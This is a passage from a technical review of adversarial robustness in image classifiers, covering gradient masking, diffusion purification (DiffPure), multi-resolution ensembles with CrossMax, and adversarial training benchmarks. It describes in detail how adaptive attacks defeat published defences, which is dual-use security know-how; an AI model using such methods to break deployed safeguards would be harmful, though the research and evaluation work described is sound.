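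A simpler reason to expect some robustness is that the method may be a form of adversarial training. The training program generates PGD or FGSM examples for every batch of images, and the total loss includes a robustness term that the paper never defines. If that term is the loss on the adversarial examples, the method is adversarial training with additional steps, and it would require most of the same computation. The 3.2 per cent of extra computation quoted in the abstract covers only the controller.

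### The 71.4 per cent claim

The table compares the method with other defences in Qassim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. BIM, the basic iterative method, applies FGSM repeatedly.

| Training (Qassim and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 10 steps | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Gradient Shielding | 71.4% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive adversarial training | 60.9% | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
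| TRADES | 57.9% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 55.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

All of these attacks follow the input gradient of the defended network. Qassim and colleagues present their method as a defence against gradient-free attacks too, but they report no results for such attacks. They also report no results for AutoAttack, transfer attacks or an attack designed for this defence.

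Doubling the number of PGD steps from ten to 20 should make the attack stronger. It lowered the accuracy of all five competing methods by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of Adaptive Gradient Shielding rose by 0.2 points. That is only 20 of the 10,000 test images, so random starting points could account for the rise. Accuracy may not have fallen because PGD had already found the worst perturbations after ten steps, or because it had become stuck. More random starts and a gradient-free attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

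Several other figures in the paper disagree:

- The abstract gives an accuracy of 84.7 per cent under FGSM on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.4 per cent in the tables.
- The abstract also reports a rise from 18.6 to 39.3 per cent on a subset of ImageNet, but the paper describes experiments only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and has no table of ImageNet results.
- For CIFAR-100, one table lists 48.9 per cent under PGD, and another lists 55.2 per cent for 10 steps and 54.6 per cent for 20.
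- The settings specify 100 passes through the training data. According to the text, the network reached 62.4 per cent after 100 passes and 71.4 per cent only after 1,000.

These discrepancies make it hard to know which training run and which version of the method produced the main result, but they don't show that the network is fragile.

The claimed accuracy is also very high for such a small network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) re-tested leading CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at the same budget. A network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width had 71.3 per cent accuracy, and one with 94 layers had 74.1 per cent. Wang used stronger attacks than Qassim and colleagues did, including one that doesn't use gradients, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if the claim held up under those attacks, an 18-layer network would match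 one of the strongest published models. Without an independent re-test, the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### A defence with obfuscated gradients, tested by its inventor

Wang mainly discusses a defence he developed, and he reports that it obfuscates gradients. Most classifiers end in a fully connected layer, which takes the inner product of the image's feature vector with a weight vector for each class. Wang replaces this step by comparing the feature vector with a prototype for each class, such as the average feature vector of its images, and picking the class with the nearest prototype.

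He argues that distances are less sensitive to small changes than inner products. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average angle between a feature vector and the weights of its own class was 66.8 degrees. For a feature vector of length 10 and weights of length 1, the inner product is about 3.9. Changing the feature vector by length 1 in the direction of the weights changes the inner product by 25 per cent. In a similar network trained with distances, the average angle between a feature vector and the correct prototype was 74.3 degrees. If the prototype also has length 10, the distance is about 12.1, and a change of length 1 alters it by at most 8 per cent.

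But the label depends on which class wins, and the relative change in one score doesn't determine that. If z is the feature vector and c_k the prototype of class k, then

$$\|z-c_k\|^2=\|z\|^2-2\,z\cdot c_k+\|c_k\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of z·c_k − ½‖c_k‖². A fully connected layer with weights c_k and biases −½‖c_k‖² would give the same labels. Using distances can therefore improve robustness only if it changes where the prototypes lie or what features the network learns.

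Wang's defence moves the prototypes by mixing stored averages from the training data with averages computed from the current batch of images. The network computes the batch averages by grouping the images according to the labels its original fully connected layer predicts. A small perturbation can change one of these labels, which makes the prototypes jump and the gradient unreliable, as with the k-winners-take-all activation.

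An early version used only the batch averages and seemed robust. Wang found that the effect came from gradient masking, and that attackers could use the original layer as a substitute. He then added the stored averages and tested the new version with a combination of attacks:

1. Attack the original fully connected layer, since a change in its predictions also shifts the prototypes.
2. Attack a smooth version of the defence that divides each image among the classes according to their probabilities.
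3. Apply the perturbations from both attacks to the real defence.
4. Run Square Attack directly on the real defence, without gradients.

He reports the lowest accuracy under this set of attacks. The table shows the results at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network (Wang) | No attack, original | No attack, with defence | Under attack, original | Under attack, with defence |
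|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 92.9% | 91.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 70 layers, first model | 93.4% | 92.0% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| 70 layers, second model | 85.3% | 82.8% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| 94 layers | 93.7% | 91.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |

The gains are modest, and accuracy on clean images falls by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. To save computation, Wang used a quarter of the test images (2,500) and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. He estimates that this raised all the accuracies under attack by about half a point. A gain of 1.6 points corresponds to only 40 images.

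The comparison may also favour the defence. The gradient attacks used exact gradients against the original networks, but against the defended ones they used substitutes that only resemble the real defence. Part of the gain could come from that mismatch, and Square Attack might not make up for it. An attacker could also design the other images in a batch to shift the prototypes and change the label of one chosen image. Wang's tests do not isolate this threat.

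## Diffusion purification and multi-resolution ensembles

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used image generators to clean pictures before classifying them, but adaptive attacks defeated PixelDefend and weakened Defense-GAN. By 2022 researchers had much better generators, called diffusion models, and tried the idea again. A 2024 defence combined two other old ideas, random input changes and voting among several predictors. Both approaches did well against AutoAttack but lost much of their measured robustness when other researchers re-tested them. Some of the re-tests contained errors too.

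### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs all the steps in reverse.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure that goes only part of the way. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise z:

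$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z.$$

For CIFAR-10, the noising process stops a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, this turns an image x into about 0.95x + 0.32z, where z is Gaussian noise. The denoising network then runs about 100 times, each time removing some noise and adding a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Diffusion models usually put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, on which a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation. Nie and colleagues expected the noise to wash out the perturbation and the denoising network to restore natural-looking detail. They proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but didn't establish how close they are when DiffPure stops adding it.

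The clean and altered versions of a single image can remain far apart after noise is added. A perturbation that changes every colour value by the full budget has an l2 length of about 3.5 on this scale. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in any one direction, so the two noisy versions are still centred about ten standard deviations apart. As in the linear explanation, the perturbation's small parts add up while the noise mostly cancels. Whether the perturbation disappears therefore depends on the denoising network.

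More noise would hide the perturbation better, but it would also erase the subject of the picture. With the amount Nie and colleagues chose, they reported that a 28-layer classifier had 89.02 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 20 random samples, its accuracy was 70.64 per cent on 512 test images. That was 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data, even though the classifier had not been retrained.

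The DiffPure paper also presents the method as a defence against unforeseen attacks. In a separate test, a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure had 70.0 per cent accuracy under an l∞ budget of 8/255, 70.9 per cent under an l2 budget of 1, and 55.0 per cent against an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing their colours.

### A gradient through a hundred steps

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including the purifier. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, and here it would have to store them for 100 runs of a large network. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. The computation is also slow, because an attack with 200 steps and 20 random samples per step purifies each image 4,000 times, which takes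 400,000 runs of the denoising network.

Researchers have tried several ways round the memory limit:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. It needs little memory, but numerical errors in the solver can spoil the gradient.
- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer steps, such as 10 instead of 100. The attacker can differentiate this shorter process exactly, but it is not quite the process the defender runs.
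- Checkpointing saves only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. In principle this gives the exact gradient, at the cost of extra computation.
- BPDA treats the purifier as a function that returns its input, as it did with PixelDefend.

BPDA works well on purifiers that change an image only slightly, such as JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make much larger, structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA's approximation is poor. This is consistent with Lee and Kim's results, in which DiffPure had 81.45 per cent accuracy under BPDA.

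### The first re-test

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with a surrogate, and they replaced AutoAttack with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 samples at each step. The table gives accuracies at 8/255 for DiffPure with the 28-layer classifier when each altered image is purified once.

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Adjoint | 74.38% |
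| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate | 46.84% |

Neither change was enough by itself. PGD with the adjoint gradient was weaker than the original attack, and AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Together, the two changes lowered it by almost 24 points. With a 70-layer classifier, the stronger attack left accuracy at 51.13 per cent. *ADBM* (2024), which used checkpointing and the full gradient, lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83 per cent.

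Adversarially trained networks of the same two sizes had up to 66.01 and 69.97 per cent accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure was now far behind them instead of ahead. Nie and colleagues had also reported that purifying images first made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, purification instead lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03 to 58.24 per cent.

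### Errors in the attack code

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the code for later attacks that claimed to use exact gradients. They found several errors, most of which made the defences look stronger than they were.

One error came from rounding the time, which determines the noise schedule. A widely used software library converts the starting time into a different number format. If the checkpointing code keeps the original format, the two versions of the time round differently and drift apart, so the attacker differentiates the denoising network at slightly different times from those at which it ran. Another error arises in purifiers that use their random noise in further calculations. The program has to replay the same noise when it recomputes a step, or it will compute the gradient of a different run.

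The most damaging error affected "guided" purifiers, which repeatedly compare the picture they are building with the input image. The input therefore affects the output by a second route, which the attack code left out. In a defence called MimicDiffusion, this is the only route, because the purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67 per cent accuracy with a 28-layer classifier. When the attack included the missing gradient, accuracy was 25.78 per cent, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

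Kassis and colleagues used their own gradient code to repeat the usual test of DiffPure, in which each altered image is purified once. Accuracy fell to 48.05 per cent after only 10 attack steps, close to what Lee and Kim had found with an approximate gradient and 200 steps. An earlier full-gradient attack, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), had left accuracy at 62.11 per cent. Better gradients meant the attack needed far fewer steps, but the much lower figures in *DiffBreak* also depend on a different way of counting.

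### One purification or many

DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same altered image may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. If an image has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the classifier, it will usually fail in a single test, and the defence will look robust. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote over ten purified copies would almost never be wrong.

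Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that single tests understate this risk. They counted an image as robust only if the classifier labeled all ten purified copies correctly. Kassis and colleagues repeated their tests on 256 CIFAR-10 images with the 70-layer classifier and a budget of 8/255, and added a majority vote.

| Attack on DiffPure | All ten correct, earlier code | All ten correct, new code | Majority correct, new code |
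|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Accuracy fell by roughly half in every row with the new gradient code. Part of the drop in the first row may come from switching the attack from PGD to AutoAttack.

The other two rows cover alternatives to the standard attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses at intermediate denoising steps to deal with vanishing gradients. *DiffHammer* targets the purifications that are easiest to fool, on the theory that averaging over all of them would mislead the attack. Under the majority vote, neither did noticeably better than the standard attack, since the 1.17-point gap amounts to only three images. On a guided purifier, DiffHammer was clearly worse. Both methods may have been compensating for faulty gradients.

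The "all ten correct" test is severe because the program purifies ten copies at every attack step and stops at the first failure. Over 100 steps, an image has up to 1,000 chances to fail. If each purification had a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the program would still record a successful attack 63 per cent of the time. A real attacker can search like this on a private copy of the system, but the defender will draw new noise when the image arrives. The 17.19 per cent figure therefore applies to an attacker with many attempts, and the single-purification figures to an attacker with one.

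### Does the purifier remove the perturbation?

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DiffPure's failure. They proved that an attack through the whole system works by changing which pictures the purifier is likely to produce. The attack changes only the denoising network's input and leaves its weights fixed, although they describe it as altering the network's parameters. In effect, the theorem says that the purifier is another neural network for the attacker to fool. It does not predict how large a perturbation this takes.

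Other evidence suggests that randomness provides much of the protection. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64 to 39.86 per cent. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested purifiers against an attacker who knows their random numbers, and concluded that they mostly evade attacks and do little to remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purification seldom restores the network's original response to an image, and more often smooths the perturbation into one that pushes consistently in one direction.

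Lee and Kim tested guidance, which keeps the purified image similar to the input. With one measure of similarity, guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70 to 93.75 per cent. But it can also preserve the perturbation in an attacked input, and accuracy under PGD fell from 38.44 to 6.88 per cent. Under BPDA, the accuracies with and without guidance were within about two points of each other, so a test using only BPDA would not have revealed this drop.

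Kassis and colleagues then built an attack against the majority vote. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently, and the added noise hides many of these changes. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through adjustable smoothing filters, so neighbouring pixels change together. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13 per cent or less when the vote was taken over 128 copies.

This attack limits LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person, instead of keeping to 8/255. The result therefore can't refute DiffPure's claim at 8/255, but it is evidence against the claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks.

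### How defenders responded

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier. It purifies each image eight times in succession, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. Under their own attack, it had 55.82 per cent accuracy with the 28-layer classifier, 9 points more than DiffPure. But eight rounds make the gradient much harder to compute, and they had to rely on surrogates, so part of the gain may be gradient masking.

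Other researchers changed the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* adds adversarial perturbations to its training, aiming to combine randomness with actual removal of the perturbations. *TARO* (2026) is designed to resist the low-frequency attack. In its tests, the attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0 per cent, but the new purifier remained substantially more robust, including against perturbations computed on that version of DiffPure. Attacks transferred from another purifier are a weak test, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for independent testing.

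At 8/255, DiffPure keeps roughly 46 to 51 per cent accuracy when an attacker has one attempt, and about 39 per cent when it takes a vote over ten copies and the attacker uses a stronger search. All these figures are upper bounds. The 39 per cent is also uncertain by about 3 points either way because it comes from only 256 images.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence inspired by human vision. Human eyes make small, constant movements, so the brain classifies an object from many slightly different views. The defence gives the network several views at once. It shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels per side to 16, 8 and 4, enlarges the small versions back to 32, and stacks them with the original. It also adds noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

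The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack changes the final output from, say, "dog" to "car", the earlier layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. They therefore trained a small linear classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions.

A plain average would be easy to exploit, because an attacker could drive one layer's score so high that it outweighs all the others. Their rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any one predictor. Suppose that three layers give these scores, and an attack has fooled the third:

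| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4 |

The average gives "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, so the rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −3) and (−11, −12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes only the cat column, to −1, 0 and −11. Finally, it takes the middle value in each column, which gives 0 for dog, −1 for cat and −3 for car, so the answer is "dog". For a network's own layers, the published code takes the third-highest value instead of the middle one.

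Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their models reached about 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and about 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding a little adversarial training raised these figures to about 78 and 51 per cent, higher than those of any published model they compared against.

Another reason for their confidence was that large perturbations computed on their network looked like the target class, while attacks on most networks produce what looks like noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be robust.

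### Where the gradient goes wrong

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first looked for gradient masking. They plotted the loss over a flat slice of the space around an image and found a surface covered in spikes. When they fixed the defense's random choices, most of the spikes disappeared, but a pronounced dip remained where gradient descent could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random choices also smoothed the surface.

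They then tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but the original evaluation code found only 60 per cent.

CrossMax was the other source of masking. In the example above, the car's final score of −3 comes from layer 2. If the attacker raises layer 1's car score by 0.5, its adjusted value goes from −4 to −3.5 and the output does not change, so the gradient for that score is zero. If the attacker raises it by 1.5, layer 1 supplies the middle value and the output rises. Until layer 1 supplies the middle value, the attacker cannot detect this progress from the gradient, much as with the k-winners-take-all activation.

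### The attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its inventors' public code. Their networks had 61.8 and 47.9 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, in line with the code's documentation. The inventors had not released the larger CIFAR-10 model that produced the 72 per cent figure, so nobody could attack it directly. The table shows accuracies on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Rows four to six each add something to the attack in the row above.

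| Attack (Zhang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Ordinary PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it handle the randomness. The largest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. The resulting perturbations also fooled the complete defence, which includes CrossMax, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding them from the attack rather than making the network robust.

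The last step used up to 100 random samples for each gradient and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one from Carlini and Wagner's attack. A group that had been evaluating the defence independently ran a second attack, which started with three times the permitted perturbation budget and reduced it to 8/255 by the end. This attack left accuracy at 13.8 and 15.9 per cent. Taking the better of the two attacks for each image left it at 10.9 and 13.6 per cent.

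Some of the perturbations looked meaningful, such as those that gave a cat features of a dog, while others looked like noise. Perturbations can therefore resemble real objects even when the network is not robust.

### The bug in the first version

The first version of this re-test reported incorrect results because each stage of its attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Ten stages could therefore change a colour value by 80/255, almost a third of the full range. Fort found the mistake while checking the attack on his own defence.

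The corrected version replaced the attack results and conclusions, and added the second group's attack. The defence still lost most of its claimed robustness but kept a little, and Zhang and colleagues now describe it as "not as robust as initially claimed". They also changed their procedure so that one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

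This check would have caught the bug immediately, because anyone can subtract one image from the other and see whether the difference exceeds 8/255. The errors that Kassis and colleagues found are harder to detect because they made attacks fail, and a failed attack leaves no adversarial example to inspect. If attackers publish their adversarial examples, a wrong claim that a defence is broken is therefore easier to correct than a wrong claim that it is robust. For a random defence, the check also has to run many times, because a single misclassification could be luck.

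### Why DiffPure kept more

With one random run per image, DiffPure kept about 46 per cent accuracy at 8/255 and the ensemble kept about 11 per cent. The amount of noise doesn't obviously explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, DiffPure's initial noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the ensemble adds noise of 0.1 twice.

The more important difference is probably that an attacker can remove CrossMax but can't leave out DiffPure's denoising network. CrossMax is a short formula at the end of the network, and replacing it with an average gives a similar network with a usable gradient. DiffPure's denoising network rebuilds the whole image, so an attacker has to find perturbations that survive it.

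Attacking DiffPure also takes far more computation, which may partly explain its remaining accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of random samples per gradient was crucial, with the benefit levelling off only at about 100. Lee and Kim used 20 against DiffPure, and Kassis and colleagues used 10 for their main CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Testing with 100 accurate gradients per step would show how much of the gap reflects real robustness.

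## Adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and the two whose claims held up both used adversarial training. This method leaves the input gradient usable but changes the weights so that an attacker who follows it finds fewer errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed FGSM examples into their training data in 2014. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as an optimisation problem:

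$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no adversarial example could exist within the budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so training uses the best perturbation that PGD finds.

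### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. For each batch of images, the program first runs PGD from a random start with the weights fixed. It then keeps the perturbations fixed and updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the altered images and their correct labels.

Suppose a colour value is 100 and the random start changes it to 97. If its gradient is positive at every step, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105, 107 and 108, then stays at 108. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed, and the program searches for a new perturbation.

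The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But in the experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

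The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, which no perturbation can change. The researchers reasoned that a boundary has to be more complicated to avoid the whole permitted region around each image than to separate only the images themselves. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network ten times wider than the original version.

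### Accuracies that held up

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

These results are in the order expected without gradient masking. More steps make PGD stronger, and an attacker with the network's own weights does better than one with a copy. Mądry and colleagues published the network and invited others to attack it. In the 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues measured 47 per cent accuracy for this defence at almost the same budget. By contrast, the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network lost almost all of its accuracy to an adaptive attack.

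The results looked even better on handwritten digits, with 89.3 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.3 after 100 PGD steps from 20 random starts. But Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that digits are a special case. Nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two undoes most changes of up to 0.3. A network that rounds its inputs this way is about as robust as the adversarially trained one, without adversarial training. A defence can therefore both hide the gradient and remove adversarial examples, as rounding does here, but rounding does not work this way on photographs.

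### How one-step training hides the gradient

Training with seven PGD steps takes eight gradient computations per batch, while training with FGSM takes two. FGSM training would therefore be preferable if it worked as well.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why it often doesn't. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust, or it can change its gradient so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations while harmful ones remain:

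$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Gradient descent can find the second solution because the weights determine both which altered images the attack produces and how the network classifies them.

They found this in an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet, using a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 in this network, compared with 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3. Its gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so it had not vanished. But the loss curved so sharply close to each image that the gradient there gave little information about the rest of the region.

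The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 26.6 per cent on one-step perturbations computed on the network itself. The error rate rose to 36.3 per cent on perturbations computed on an ordinary network of a different design, even though an attacker using these knew less about the trained network.

During adversarial training, a network can weaken perturbations computed from its own gradient by changing that gradient. To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues also trained on perturbations computed on other networks, whose weights stayed fixed. One of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers did not have its weights. Mądry and colleagues note that projected gradient descent (PGD) can still reliably fool networks trained this way when the attacker has full access.

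### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training needed only a small change, which was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget instead of from the image. They tested the networks using 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 (Wong and colleagues) | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
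| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

When they stopped the first run early, the network had 38.86 per cent accuracy under PGD, so in the full run it had become fairly robust before losing all its robustness. They named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting". The failed FGSM training run that Gomes reported shows the same pattern.

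*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. The table is consistent with this explanation. If a value starts at a random point between −8 and 8, moves by 8 in the gradient's direction, and is then clipped to the budget, its root-mean-square change is about 6.5. With a step of 10, it is 7.1. With a step of 16, every value ends at exactly −8 or 8, as in FGSM from the image itself, and training collapsed in both cases.

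But a random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. The same paper found that it fails when larger perturbations are allowed, and in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th to the 70th pass through the training data. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the success of fast adversarial training to its ability to recover from overfitting. FGSM training without a random start still produced a robust network if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared.

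Other remedies are meant to keep the gradient informative. GradAlign trains the network so that its gradients at the clean and altered images align. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, add penalties against gradient masking and report results comparable to those of multi-step training. However, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) concludes that existing methods don't adequately explain how the collapse happens.

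Multi-step adversarial training is much less prone to gradient masking than single-step training. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so sharp curvature next to the image would not be enough to defeat it. The network would need misleading gradients throughout the permitted region. This makes masking harder but not impossible, and *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claims that multi-step training can still lead to it.

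### RobustBench and the effect of scale

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. To make a fixed test reasonably reliable, it admits only defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. The first rule excludes thermometer encoding, the second DiffPure and the third Defense-GAN.

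The table shows some of the leaderboard's earlier CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255.

| Year | Network (Croce and colleagues) | Additional training images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34 layers, TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 28 layers | 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 70 layers | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70 layers | Extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
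| 2021 | 70 layers | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |

Of the two 70-layer networks in the same 2020 paper, the one trained with extra images had almost 9 points higher robust accuracy. Larger networks also did better. With the 100 million generated images, accuracy under attack rose from 58.50 per cent with 18 layers to 63.38 per cent with 28 and 66.10 per cent with 70. The returns eventually shrink, since another 2021 method gained only 0.38 points when the network grew from 70 to 106 layers.

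CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* reports that 70-layer networks had reached 71.1 per cent by 2023. The 94-layer network that Wang re-tested in June 2026 reached 74.1 per cent without his prototype defence.

ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test models on it at half the budget, 4/255. The Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with PGD kept 56.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training methods on a 28-layer convolutional network. With every method, the network did much worse under attack than the Swin transformer, with 39 to 43 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy on clean images was 62 to 67 per cent.

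### Variants that overstate their robustness

Adversarial training can still produce a network with a masked gradient. One form of it, TRADES, trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar predictions for each image and its adversarial version. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask the gradient at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight given to similar predictions. The TRADES network in the table kept 53.08 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, so the problem depends on the training run and doesn't discredit the method.

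AutoAttack can also be too weak. Talluri describes work by Guo and colleagues on "imbalanced gradients", which arise when one term of the attack's loss dominates the others and pulls the search in a poor direction. Their attack, which corrects for this, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Luo and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 500. They report that accuracy fell sharply for two training methods, MART and UIAT, and was more stable for their own, HICAT. They suggest that MART and UIAT depended partly on a loss surface that hinders attacks.

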